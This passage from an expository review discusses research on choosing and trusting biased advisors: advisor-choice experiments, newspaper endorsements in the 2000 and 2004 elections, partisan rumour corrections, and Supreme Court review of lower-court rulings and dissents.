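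The certainty-seekers did worst because they confused credible advice with useful advice. They chose whichever advisor was more likely to send a message that made the ball's colour certain. Under commission, when 70 per cent of the balls are one colour, the opposed advisor sends such a message 49 per cent of the time and the like-minded one only 21 per cent. But the opposed advisor sends these messages only when the ball is the more common colour, which the participant would have guessed anyway.

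Most people had reasons for their rules. When Charness and colleagues asked them to write advice for a future participant, with a small prize for the most useful, about 70 per cent described a clear method. Confirmation-seekers often recommended the advisor who was most accurate about the more common colour, since that colour was more likely to come up. But that accuracy helps little if someone will guess the more common colour anyway.

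Contradiction-seekers saw that they needed help with the rarer colour and recommended the advisor most likely to report it. They overlooked that, under commission, this advisor also reports the rarer colour when the ball is the other colour. Participants who followed the best rule often also required a report of the rarer colour to be conclusive, so that, as one participant put it, "you know that the ball is definitely orange".

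People often prefer like-minded sources because they are attached to their opinions or doubt the honesty of the other side. Neither explanation works here, since participants had no attachment to the colour of a ball and knew how each advisor behaved. Charness and colleagues conclude that confirmation-seeking can simply be a reasoning error. Their tests of reasoning ability support this, since 52 per cent of people in the top quarter of scores followed the best rule, compared with 13 per cent in the bottom quarter.

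The error was mainly in choosing the advisor rather than in using the advice. In half of the sessions, the experimenters also assigned advisors to participants, and the followers of each of the four rules guessed better with the better advisor. Charness and colleagues estimate that the confirmation-seekers in these sessions would have achieved 77 per cent of the possible improvement, instead of 41 per cent, if they had always had the better advisor.

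### When the opponent is more reliable

The two advisors in that experiment were equally biased, but in practice an opponent may be more reliable than an ally. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) tested whether people can weigh a source's reliability against the direction of its bias. All their sources have a bias by commission. Each expert reports the true colour of a ball if he knows it. If he does not, a "blue expert" says "blue" and a "red expert" says "red".

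Suppose the decision-maker's default is right with probability p. The like-minded expert misleads her only when her default is wrong, and he then makes a false report with probability m. The opposed expert misleads her only when her default is right, with probability n. If she follows whichever expert she consults, her chance of a mistake is (1 − p)m with the like-minded expert and pn with the opposed one. The opposed expert is therefore better only if

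n < m(1 − p)/p.

An opponent who can make false reports may still be the better advisor, but the surer the decision-maker is of her default, the larger the advantage in reliability he needs. If she is 60 per cent sure, his rate of false reports has to be less than two-thirds of the like-minded expert's. If she is 80 per cent sure, it has to be less than a quarter.

Montanari and Nunnari recruited 201 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants, and assigned each to one of four conditions. Blue was always the more common colour, so the blue expert was like-minded. Participants played five rounds and saw the result after each. They received $1 for taking part and another $1 if their guess in a randomly selected round was correct.

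| Share of blue balls | False reports, like-minded and opposed | Best possible accuracy with the like-minded expert | Best possible accuracy with the opposed expert | How often people chose the like-minded expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% and 50% | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 50% and 50% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% and 30% | 72% | 82% | 24% |
| 80% | 70% and 30% | 86% | 80% | 24% |

The opposed expert is the better choice only when 60 per cent of the balls are blue and the experts differ in reliability. People chose him 76 per cent of the time in that condition. They chose him equally often when 80 per cent of the balls were blue, although his advice was useless then because a participant who hears him say "red" should still guess blue. People seem to have chosen the more reliable expert without asking whether his advice could improve their guess.

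Montanari and Nunnari suggest that people gave too little weight to the share of blue balls and followed a simple rule of listening to the most reliable source. People may also have wanted certainty. With 80 per cent blue balls and unequal reliability, the opposed expert sends a conclusive message 56 per cent of the time and the like-minded one only 6 per cent. But as in the other experiment, the opposed expert's conclusive messages only confirm the default.

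A taste for certainty cannot be the whole explanation, because participants did not fully believe conclusive messages. When the blue expert says "red", the ball is certainly red, yet participants guessed red only 83 per cent of the time. Calvert's argument depends on this kind of advice, which goes against the advisor's leaning. Participants also put too much trust in advice that matched the advisor's leaning. With 80 per cent blue balls, they should have ignored the red expert when he said "red", but they followed him 62 per cent of the time.

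People did worse because of these mistakes. When the opposed expert was the better choice, they did 15 percentage points better than if they had always guessed blue, but perfect choices and inferences would have gained them 28. When the opposed expert was more reliable but useless, they did 3 points worse than if they had ignored the experts, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

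In both experiments, when the two sources were equally prone to false reports, participants correctly chose the like-minded source about two-thirds of the time. How strongly the urn favoured one colour made little difference in either experiment. Both also suggest that many people judge a source by a single feature, such as its leaning or its reliability, and do not work out when its message would change their decision. The stakes were low, particularly in Montanari and Nunnari's experiment, but carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the mistakes in the Santa Barbara experiment, because participants did so well on its control problems.

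### Learning whom to trust from experience

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells a decision-maker how often her advisors make false reports. She has to judge them from experience, often without finding out who was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) studied how people do this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. Their participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, decided which contained more, and stated how confident they were. They then heard a virtual advisor's opinion in a recorded voice and could revise their answer. In each experiment, about half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual answers.

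One experiment, with 46 people, tested the effects of advisors' accuracy and agreement separately. Some advisors were right 80 per cent of the time and others 60 per cent, and in each group one advisor agreed with the participant more often than another. With feedback, people trusted the accurate advisors more, although agreement also raised their trust somewhat. Without feedback, their trust ratings depended on agreement, not accuracy. They trusted the agreeable but inaccurate advisor even though he agreed slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The accurate advisors still had somewhat more influence on their answers.

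Another experiment is more directly relevant to whether opponents can be useful. Its three advisors were all right about 70 per cent of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed with a correct first answer. The "bias-sharing" advisor agreed 80 per cent of the time if the participant was confident and 60 per cent if she was unsure. The "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and the "unbiased" one agreed 70 per cent of the time in both cases. All three agreed with wrong first answers 30 per cent of the time.

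The anti-bias advisor was designed to be most helpful when the participant needed help, which made him the most informative. A participant who is 60 per cent sure of her first answer and makes the best use of the advice will be right 76 per cent of the time with the anti-bias advisor, 70 per cent with the unbiased one and 64 per cent with the bias-sharing one. If she is 90 per cent sure, none of the advisors should change her answer. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated an ideal observer to measure the information gained from each advisor over the whole task. The anti-bias advisor scored 15.78, the unbiased one 14.74 and the bias-sharing one 14.63, so his advantage was only about 7 or 8 per cent.

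The 25 participants who received feedback trusted the anti-bias advisor most and the bias-sharing advisor least, even though the feedback showed all three advisors to be equally accurate. The participants seem to have noticed which advisor helped them. The bias-sharing advisor also had the least influence on their answers, though the evidence for differences in influence was weaker.

The 23 participants without feedback trusted and followed the bias-sharing advisor most. They clearly preferred him to the unbiased advisor, but their preference for him over the anti-bias advisor was small enough to be due to chance. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people without feedback use their own confidence in its place. If they are sure of an answer and the advisor agrees, they conclude that he is reliable. This works well if his mistakes are independent of theirs, but it also leads them to trust an advisor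 who makes the same mistakes. In computer simulations of larger groups, agents who judged one another in this way came to trust those who shared their bias, especially when feedback was rare.

The anti-bias advisor only loosely resembles an opponent, because he has no leaning towards either box and no stake in the answer. Pescetelli and Yeung state that the labels describe patterns of agreement, not actual biases. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn to value advice that does not merely repeat their own judgement, which is a weaker claim than that they can learn to value an opponent.

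Attempts to extend the finding have had little success. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter by Jaquiery from the same laboratory, reports two studies in which people chose between the bias-sharing and anti-bias advisors without feedback on the advice. They picked the bias-sharing advisor 55 per cent of the time in a laboratory study with 24 people and 47 per cent in an online study with 50, and neither figure differs reliably from an even split. The laboratory study also did not reproduce the bias-sharing advisor's greater influence. In the online study, people's answers improved by about 2 percentage points after advice from the anti-bias advisor and not at all after advice from the bias-sharing one, but people did not choose the anti-bias advisor reliably more often.

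### Whether people can recognise a useful opponent

These experiments give little reason to think that people can recognise a useful opponent from a description of his bias. Charness and colleagues found that when sources were biased by omission, people chose the useful opponent only about half the time, and some of them did so because they always consulted the other side. Montanari and Nunnari found that most people chose a more reliable opponent whether or not he could help them.

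Feedback probably matters more than any description. In another of Jaquiery's experiments, people estimated the dates of historical events and then chose between an accurate advisor and one who stayed close to their own estimates. Those who had received feedback while getting to know the advisors chose the accurate one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those who had not. Only 33 people took part, but the difference was large. Many real decisions offer no such feedback. A head teacher who bans phones, for example, cannot see how the year would have gone without the ban.

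Outside the laboratory, people also have attachments that experiments with coloured balls cannot create. *Biases in Information Selection and Processing*, a survey study published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2024, asked people to choose between optimistic and pessimistic headlines about the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who were already pessimistic tended to choose pessimistic headlines, and people who received the article they had not chosen discounted what it said. Calvert's argument does not justify this preference, since a headline usually reveals the article's conclusion and leaves little room for surprise.

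If decision-makers go wrong mainly when choosing a source, an institution can prevent the mistake by choosing for them. Charness and colleagues suggest that showing people information they would not have sought could be particularly effective, since their participants could use a good advisor even when they had failed to choose one. Teaching people to reason better about sources might also help, but the researchers did not test this.

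## Whether surprising endorsements persuade: newspapers in US elections

In Montanari and Nunnari's experiment, participants only partly believed advice that went against the advisor's leaning, even when it had to be true. Newspaper endorsements show how people respond to such advice when they have political loyalties and must judge the source's bias for themselves. Before an election, many American newspapers publish an editorial recommending a candidate, and readers often know which party the paper usually supports. Chiang and Knight's *Media Bias and Influence* (2009) uses the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections to test whether readers respond more to an endorsement that goes against the newspaper's leaning.

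### How much to believe an endorsement

In the model, voters know the candidates' political positions but not their quality, such as competence or integrity. A newspaper knows more about quality, though not everything. It endorses the Democrat if its information in his favour is strong enough, and a left-leaning paper has a lower threshold than a right-leaning one. Readers know the paper's threshold but see only its endorsement, so they have to estimate how strong the information was.

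Suppose the information is a number z with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on 0), and higher values favour the Democrat. The paper endorses him if z is above a threshold p, and otherwise endorses the Republican. The average of z is then

φ(p)/(1 − Φ(p)) after a Democratic endorsement, and −φ(p)/Φ(p) after a Republican one.

Here Φ(p) is the chance that z is below p, and φ(p) is the height of the bell curve at p. Chiang and Knight measure an endorsement's credibility by the size of this average. For a neutral paper, credibility is 0.8 whichever candidate it endorses. For a paper that endorses the Democrat 90 per cent of the time, it is about 0.2 when the paper endorses the Democrat and about 1.75 when it endorses the Republican.

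The surprising endorsement is nine times as credible as the expected one but only one-ninth as common, so their effects cancel out on average. A slanted paper therefore cannot systematically help its party if readers discount its advice correctly. Similarly, an advisor's known bias doesn't push up the budget in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Votes can measure an endorsement's credibility because a newspaper has many readers, and some are always close enough to undecided that a small change in belief can change their vote, though it won't sway a committed voter. Chiang and Knight assume that voters' positions are spread evenly, so the share who change their vote is proportional to how far the endorsement shifts beliefs.

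### What happened in 2000 and 2004

In the months before both elections, the National Annenberg Election Survey asked hundreds of different people each day how they intended to vote and which newspaper they read most often. Chiang and Knight compared readers of the same paper before and after its endorsement, allowing for day-to-day national changes. Comparing readers of different papers would have exaggerated the effect, because people tend to choose papers they agree with. The data cover 32,014 people, but only 12 per cent of the interviews took place after the endorsement.

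Chiang and Knight estimated each paper's slant from its owner and its readers' voting intentions before the endorsement. Three-quarters of *New York Times* readers supported Al Gore, the Democrat, and other papers with the same owner tended to endorse Democrats. From this, they estimated that the *Times* had a 90 per cent chance of endorsing Gore in 2000 and a 10 per cent chance of endorsing George W. Bush.

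| Newspaper | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Endorsed in 2000 | Readers persuaded, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| *Dallas Morning News* | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |
| *Washington Post* | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| *Denver Post* | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |

Chiang and Knight calculated the figures in the last column from a single estimate for all papers in both elections, that one extra unit of credibility persuades 2.9 per cent of readers. They multiplied this effect by the credibility of each endorsement. The plausible range for the effect is wide, from about 0.4 to 5.4 per cent. By the same calculation, the *New York Times* would have persuaded about 5 per cent of its readers if it had endorsed Bush. Even the *Sun-Times* had a 42 per cent chance of endorsing Bush, so its choice was only mildly surprising.

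The evidence also comes mainly from 2004. When Chiang and Knight estimated the effect separately for each election, they found 4.7 per cent in 2004 but only 1.5 per cent in 2000, which could be due to chance. Using the 2000 estimate alone would cut the *Denver Post*'s estimated effect to about 1.6 per cent.

When Chiang and Knight treated all endorsements alike, regardless of credibility, the average effect was about 1 per cent and could be due to chance. When they included both credibility and the endorsement itself, only credibility mattered. This suggests that readers discount a newspaper's slant, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small systematic advantage for the party it favours.

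### Other explanations

A surprising endorsement might work better simply because of who reads the paper. Most readers of a liberal paper already support the Democrat, so endorsing him can win over few people, while endorsing the Republican can win over many. Chiang and Knight therefore repeated the analysis using only readers who called themselves moderate, and the effect rose from 2.9 to 5.1 per cent. This makes the explanation less likely, although moderates who read a liberal paper may still be more firmly Democratic than moderates who read a conservative one.

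Errors in the estimate of slant could also create a false effect. If the survey interviewed too many of a paper's Democratic readers before the paper endorsed the Republican, the endorsement would look more surprising and more persuasive than it was. Simulations suggested that such errors make little difference. Chiang and Knight also estimated slant from each paper's endorsements since 1960, without using its readers' opinions, and found a similar effect. But when they estimated it from the opinions of everyone in the paper's area instead of its readers, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

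Candidate quality is a more serious problem. DeLuca points out in *Newspaper Endorsements and the Importance of Candidate Quality in Politics* that a very biased newspaper abandons its usual party only when one candidate is much better than the other. Voters may notice the difference too, and would move towards the better candidate even without an endorsement. Comparing the same paper's readers before and after the endorsement removes any advantage the candidate had all along, but not the effect of other events around the same time, such as a successful campaign visit.

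Chiang and Knight looked for signs of this in the dates of endorsements. Of 69 newspapers that endorsed on one of the last three Sundays before both elections, 45 per cent chose the same Sunday each time, and most of the others moved by only a week. Newspapers therefore seem to follow a schedule more than they respond to events, but Chiang and Knight accept that they cannot rule out the explanation.

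DeLuca (2023), in *The Influence of Biased Local Newspaper Endorsements*, controlled for candidate quality by comparing counties within the same race for governor or US senator, where voters choose between the same candidates but read different local papers. Credible endorsements raised a candidate's vote share by about 1.3 percentage points. Candidate quality explained about three-quarters of the raw correlation between endorsements and electoral success. The comparison still assumes that nothing local influenced both editors and voters, such as a candidate's popularity in her home area. The 1.3 points is also an average over everyone who voted in a county, including people who never saw the paper, so it is not directly comparable with Chiang and Knight's figures for readers.

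Novelty could also matter, since a newspaper that changes sides may attract attention whether or not readers learn anything about the candidates. Casas, Fawaz and Trindade (*Surprise me if you can*, 2014) provide some evidence against this. They used prices on Intrade, a website where people bet on the result, to measure how Barack Obama's chances changed on days when large newspapers made endorsements in 2008 and 2012. Some endorsements went against the newspaper's past choices. Others went against the political language of its articles, judged by its similarity to that of each party's members of Congress. Endorsements that clashed with a newspaper's language had no detectable effect, although they should have been at least as novel as those that broke with its past choices.

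Other results in that study fit less well with the idea that advice against type persuades most. In a tied race, a Democratic endorsement from a paper that usually backed Republicans raised Obama's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent, and a Republican endorsement from a paper that usually backed Democrats lowered it to about 45. Neither effect was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The clearest effect came when papers with conservative language endorsed the Republican, which lowered Obama's chance to about 41 per cent. But these endorsements came on only 14 days, and the prices measure traders' expectations rather than readers' votes.

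### Politicians who speak against their party

An experiment can avoid many of these problems, because the researcher decides at random who hears which speaker. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested corrections of a false rumour about the health reform that President Obama signed in 2010. According to the rumour, officials on "death panels" would decide who deserved care, and elderly patients would have to discuss euthanasia with the government.

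In May 2010, Berinsky divided about 1,700 American adults into five groups. One group read nothing, another read a news story containing only the rumour, and the other three read the rumour and a correction citing medical and retirement organisations. For one of these three groups, the story ended with a further denial from the Republican senator John Isakson, and for another, with one from the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer. The last two columns of the table cover only the 55 per cent of participants who passed two tests of careful reading.

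| What people read | Rejected the rumour, everyone | Rejected the rumour, careful readers | Supported the reform, careful readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 42% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 46% |
| The same, with the Republican's denial | 58% | 69% | 48% |
| The same, with the Democrat's denial | 54% | 60% | 37% |

Among careful readers, the Republican's denial worked best for both Republicans and Democrats. Democrats responded less to Blumenauer, a fellow Democrat, which suggests that they weren't simply following their party. But the nine-point difference between the two politicians could be due to chance, and among all participants the three corrections were about equally effective. There is stronger evidence that the speaker affected support for the reform, which was 11 points higher after the Republican's denial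 than after the Democrat's.

The two politicians worded their denials differently, but Berinsky later surveyed 1,354 people and found that they considered the denials equally strong. However, Isakson had helped to draft the provisions that the rumour misrepresented, so he was defending his own work as well as speaking against his party's interest. His denial was therefore less surprising than his party label suggests.

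The effect soon faded. Berinsky interviewed 699 of the careful readers again about a week later. Among those who had read the Republican's denial, the share rejecting the rumour fell from 68 to 58 per cent, almost the same as among people who had read nothing. In a second experiment that autumn, 60 per cent of those who read the rumour with Isakson's denial rejected it, against 48 per cent of those who read the rumour alone. A month later, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Berinsky suggests that a correction becomes less effective partly because it repeats the rumour and makes it more familiar.

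### Which newspaper to read

These studies give some evidence that people find advice more credible when it goes against the source's usual leaning. But they measure how people react to a source they already read or were given by a researcher, so they do not show that an opposed source is the best one to choose. Chiang and Knight's model implies that a voter should choose a paper that shares her leaning.

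Suppose a voter leans towards the Democrats, so that she would vote for their candidate in 69 elections out of 100 if she knew everything the editors know. In Letterie and Swank's model, the best paper for her makes the choices she would make herself, endorsing the Democrat in exactly those 69. By the model's formulas, a neutral paper is worth about three-quarters as much to her, and a paper that leans equally far towards the Republicans only about 5 per cent as much. The Republican-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat would be very credible, but it endorses the Republican 69 times in 100, and those endorsements give her hardly any reason to switch.

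The choice between a like-minded paper and an opposed one matters much less for voters who are nearly undecided. If a voter would choose the Democrat in 54 elections out of 100, a paper that leans equally far towards the Republicans is worth 98 per cent as much to her as one that shares her leaning. Chiang and Knight also found moderate readers the easiest to persuade, so surprising endorsements may have their largest effect on the people who lose least by reading an opposed paper.

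Endorsements can also improve an election result without being useful to most readers. DeLuca found that they change the winner in only a few very close races, but that they almost always help the better candidate there.

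## Judges who rule against their own leaning: oversight in US federal courts

Newspaper readers cannot check what the editors know about a candidate, but an overseer can usually check a subordinate's decision. She has time to check only a few, though, so she has to guess which are likely to be wrong. The US Supreme Court has this problem. District courts hold trials, regional courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court chooses which of the appeals courts' decisions to review. Under Warren Burger, chief justice from 1969 to 1986, it took about 7 per cent of the search-and-seizure cases appealed to it.

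### Which rulings need checking

*Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models a court's decision whether to admit evidence from a police search. The more intrusive the search, the stronger the argument for excluding the evidence, and each court wants to exclude it once the intrusiveness passes a certain cut-off. A liberal court has a lower cut-off than a conservative one, so they disagree only about searches that fall between the two cut-offs.

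The lower court learns all the facts and then rules. The higher court knows the lower court's leaning and sees its ruling and some of the facts, such as whether the police had a warrant and whether they searched a home or a car. It does not see facts that emerge only from careful study of the evidence, such as whether the police had good enough grounds for the search. It can let the ruling stand, or it can use resources to review the case, learn all the facts and impose its own view. The lower court's judges want their view to prevail, and they also dislike reversals, which damage their reputation.

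If a liberal lower court admits the evidence, a conservative higher court has no reason to review the case, because it would have admitted the evidence too. Cameron and colleagues call this the "Nixon goes to China" result, after the anti-communist president who visited Beijing in 1972, and note that it resembles Calvert's argument. Similarly, a strict head teacher need not investigate when her most lenient colleague confiscates a pupil's phone.

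If the lower court excludes the evidence, the higher court cannot tell whether the search was too intrusive or the lower court is taking advantage of the hidden facts. If the higher court reviewed every such ruling, the lower court would always obey and the reviews would be wasted. If it reviewed none, the lower court would rule as it liked. In equilibrium, the higher court reviews just enough of these rulings to make the lower court indifferent between obeying and disobeying. If the lower court loses 1 when a case is decided against its preference and a further ε when it is reversed, the review rate is 1/(1 + ε), so judges who mind reversals more need less checking. But if the visible facts suggest a very intrusive search, the higher court lets the exclusion stand.

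Cameron and colleagues give an example in which the cut-offs are 0 and 1, the higher court counts a review as half as bad as a wrong decision, and ε is also a half. The hidden facts move each search up or down the scale by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Of 100 searches that score 0.3 on their visible facts, the lower court admits the evidence in about 52, and the higher court reviews none of these. The lower court excludes the evidence in the other 48, and the higher court would disagree with half of those exclusions. The higher court reviews two-thirds of the exclusions, or 32 cases, and corrects 16 of the 24 mistakes. Reviewing 32 of the 100 cases at random would correct only about eight mistakes and give the lower court less reason to obey.

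A ruling against the lower court's leaning helps the overseer even though she leaves it unchanged, because she can spend her time on other cases.

The higher court's response to an exclusion also depends on the lower court's cut-off. If that cut-off were 0.5 instead of 0, the higher court would not review any exclusions of evidence from searches that score 0.3, because too few of them would be mistakes. This is a version of the ally principle, since a subordinate whose views are closer to the overseer's needs less checking.

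### The search-and-seizure cases

Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 appeals court decisions that the losing side asked the Supreme Court to review between 1972 and 1986. A random sample of more than 1,100 decisions contained only 18 that the Court reviewed, so they added all the other reviewed cases and weighted the data to correct for the addition. They used the visible facts of each search to score how intrusive it was, and estimated the leaning of the judge who wrote the opinion from details such as which president appointed the judge and whether the judge had been a prosecutor. They assumed that the Burger Court was at least as conservative on these questions as almost all the panels below it.

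| Appeals court's ruling | Judge who wrote it | Estimated chance of review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence admitted | Liberal or conservative | Near zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches |
| Evidence excluded | More liberal | About 50%, however intrusive the search |
| Evidence excluded | More conservative | About 50% for less intrusive searches, 18% for more intrusive ones |

The difference between admitted and excluded evidence is large and statistically clear, although the 50 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 77. But a simpler explanation for the difference is that conservative justices review liberal rulings because they dislike them. Separating the two explanations would require lower courts ideologically on both sides of the Supreme Court, and nearly all were on the same side. The fall from 50 to 18 per cent for conservative judges is better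 evidence for the model, because it depends on both the facts and the judge, but it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

Cameron and colleagues also point out that they studied one area of law under one chief justice, and that the Supreme Court often takes cases to settle new questions rather than to correct mistakes. Lindquist, Haire and Songer's later study, *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals*, examines whole circuits, the regional divisions of the appeals courts. It finds that the Supreme Court's reviews respond to how often a circuit's judges dissent and reverse, and to how far the circuit's goals conflict with the Supreme Court's.

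### A colleague from the other party

An overseer can also learn from someone who saw the subordinate make the decision. Appeals courts normally sit in panels of three randomly chosen judges, and researchers have long found that judges vote differently depending on who sits with them. McCloud (2025) defines *panel effects* as the influence of colleagues' preferences on a judge's vote.

Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, argued that a judge from the other party acts as a whistleblower. If two judges want to ignore a Supreme Court doctrine that blocks the ruling they prefer, a third who benefits from the doctrine can expose them in a dissent. Cross and Tiller studied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute from 1984 until the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in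 2024. Their data were 155 decisions by the appeals court in Washington, D.C., between 1991 and 1995. They classified judges by the party of the president who appointed them, and agency decisions as liberal or conservative mainly by who challenged them.

| Panel | Followed the doctrine when it suited the majority | Followed it when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from one party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
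| Two judges from one party, one from the other | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

The difference between 33 and 62 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 21 cases in one group, its true size could be from about 5 to 50 percentage points. In a regression on all the cases, the effect of a mixed panel was marginally significant.

If the majority was simply compromising with the third judge, mixed panels should also have followed the doctrine less often when it suited the majority but not him. They followed it slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

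A harder problem is that *Chevron* allowed a court to reject an agency's reading if the statute was clear, so a panel that did so was not necessarily disobeying the doctrine. Cross and Tiller accept that nobody can prove disobedience in a single case and rely on the overall pattern instead.

Cross and Tiller also doubt that fear of reversal explains their result. The Supreme Court reviews very few cases, and in those years it was mostly Republican and fairly conservative, so Republican judges had little reason to fear it. Yet they often upheld liberal agency decisions when a Democrat sat on the panel with them. Cross and Tiller suggest that the third judge makes his colleagues notice their own bias. If so, he helps the overseer by persuading the majority, without her needing to hear from him.

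Later research gives mixed support. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2009) describes strong partisanship on one-party panels. Under President George W. Bush, for example, panels of three Democratic appointees were especially likely to strike down conservative agency decisions. But *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018) examined more than 1,600 *Chevron* decisions from the federal appeals courts over eleven years and found no statistically significant whistleblower or panel effects. It also found that the doctrine itself restrained partisanship considerably. Its sample is about ten times as large as Cross and Tiller's and covers more than one court, so it is the better guide to how panels applied *Chevron*.

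Panel effects do appear in other areas of law, where researchers disagree about the cause. Kim (2009), in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, found that judges on mixed panels in sex discrimination cases did not seem to vote with Supreme Court review in mind, but did vote differently depending on where the rest of their circuit stood. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, objected that this analysis ignores doctrine, which gives a whistleblowing judge his power. Kim replied in *Exploring Panel Effects* that the study was not meant to test their theory, though the theory needed updating.

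In *Deferring, Deliberating, or Dodging Review*, Hinkle, Nelson and Hazelton used search-and-seizure cases from 1953 to 2010 to compare three explanations for how an outnumbered judge influences the other two on a panel. The other two may simply go along with that judge, be persuaded, or want to avoid a review. They found some evidence for all three explanations, and the strongest for avoiding review.

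### Whose dissent is worth hearing

A dissent could inform an overseer even if the threat of one rarely changes a ruling. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) extended Cameron and colleagues' model by adding a colleague who can dissent and who wants the higher court to reverse rulings he dislikes. The higher court will learn the facts if it reviews the case, so the colleague gains nothing by raising a false alarm. But reviews take time and effort, so the higher court also needs to know how serious the violation is. If the colleague dissents from slight violations as well as grave ones, his dissents are less informative and the higher court acts on fewer of them.

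Suppose that the strength of the case for a liberal ruling is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The majority would rule liberally in every case, but the higher court wants a liberal ruling only when the strength is above 0.8. A liberal ruling at 0.1 is therefore a more serious violation than one at 0.7. The table uses the numbers behind the graphs in Beim et al., but assumes that dissenting has no downside for the majority's colleague.

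| Colleague's own cut-off | Liberal rulings he dissents from | Disputed cases in which the majority obeys | Chance of review after a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as the majority) | None | 27% | – |
| 0.44 | Those below 0.44 | 55% | 36% |
| 0.8 (same as the higher court) | Those below 0.8 | 35% | 26% |

A colleague who shares the higher court's views exactly is better than none, but he dissents so often that the majority has less to fear from each dissent. In this example, the best colleague's views lie a little over halfway from the majority's to the higher court's. He never dissents, because the majority obeys the higher court in exactly those cases where he otherwise would.

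Beim and colleagues prove that a perfect ally of the overseer dissents too often, even if he accounts for the cost of reviews. He decides whether to dissent only after the majority has ruled, so he considers the case in front of him and not how his readiness to dissent affects which rulings the majority will risk. The most useful dissenter leans far enough towards the overseer to object to grave violations but is friendly enough to the majority to let slight ones pass.

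The same researchers tested part of this theory in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2016). The overseer in this study is the full circuit, whose judges can vote to rehear a panel's decision together (*en banc*). They do so in about 1 per cent of cases. The data cover 5,589 panel decisions from 1986 to 2002, including 792 that the full circuit agreed to rehear. Beim and colleagues focused on decisions that leaned the same way as the panel, such as a liberal ruling by a panel more liberal than its circuit. They treated the panel member who leaned furthest in the circuit's direction as the potential whistleblower.

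When that judge dissented, the estimated chance of a rehearing was 17 per cent (plausible range 10 to 26) if his leaning matched the majority's, and 3 per cent (1 to 5) if it was as far from theirs as possible. Dissents also mattered most when the circuit had most reason to distrust the panel. A dissent raised the chance of a rehearing from 5 to 51 per cent for panels as far from their circuit as possible, and from 0.3 to 4 per cent for panels close to their circuit.

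By the same logic, the circuit should have more confidence in a decision when an ideologically distant colleague does not dissent. Beim and colleagues found this effect, but it was tiny because full circuits hardly ever rehear unanimous decisions.

Other features of the cases could explain why dissents from the majority's natural allies are so effective. Beim and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because judges are assigned to panels at random. They also found that the dissenter's leaning made no difference when the panel had ruled against its own leaning, as the theory predicts. But judges choose when to dissent, and a judge close to the majority presumably does so mainly when the ruling is plainly wrong. The full circuit might have noticed such a ruling without the dissent, just as voters may notice a weak candidate without help from a newspaper.

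### Other overseers

Any overseer who relies on complaints has a similar problem. Beim and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz that Congress often does better to wait for citizens and interest groups to complain about an agency than to patrol it. If complaints are more informative when they are rare, the overseer should want complaining to be somewhat burdensome. Lawyers for the losing side complain as part of their job, and their claim that a ruling conflicts with precedent means little until someone checks it. Cameron and colleagues report a study in which more than half of all petitions to the Supreme Court claimed such a conflict, and over a tenth claimed six or more.

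The overseer must also know which side of her position a subordinate is on. Federal judges' leanings are unusually easy to identify, since each judge has an appointing president and a public record. But *Linking Party to Judicial Ideology in American Courts*, Pinello's review of 84 studies, finds that party accounts for less than half of the variation in federal judges' ideology. An overseer who relied on party alone would sometimes mistake a conservative judge for a liberal one, and would then trust the rulings she most needed to check.

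Career incentives could cause a similar mistake. An employee who hopes for promotion may decide against his own leaning to seem loyal, even when the facts support that leaning. His manager therefore could not safely leave decisions against his leaning unchecked. Lower federal judges have little to gain by pleasing the Supreme Court beyond avoiding reversals, because it cannot promote, dismiss or reward them.

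Dissents also work best when the overseer can easily see them. According to *Sound the Alarm?*, an article on how divided panels negotiate, a majority may satisfy or neutralise a potential dissenter by leaving the decision unpublished and so giving up its force as a precedent. The majority still gets the result it wants in that case, but the overseer may never learn that anyone objected.

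## An advisor with a different opinion works harder: Che and Kartik's model

Most of the advisors described so far already have their information, and the decision-maker only has to get them to report it honestly. Often, though, someone first has to do the tedious work of finding the information, and the decision-maker usually can't see how hard her advisor tries. A colleague who reports that he found no useful research may have searched for a week or for ten minutes. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) showed that an advisor searches harder if he disagrees with the decision-maker, even if he is no more able than a like-minded advisor and wants the same outcome as she does.

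### Searching, disclosing and deciding

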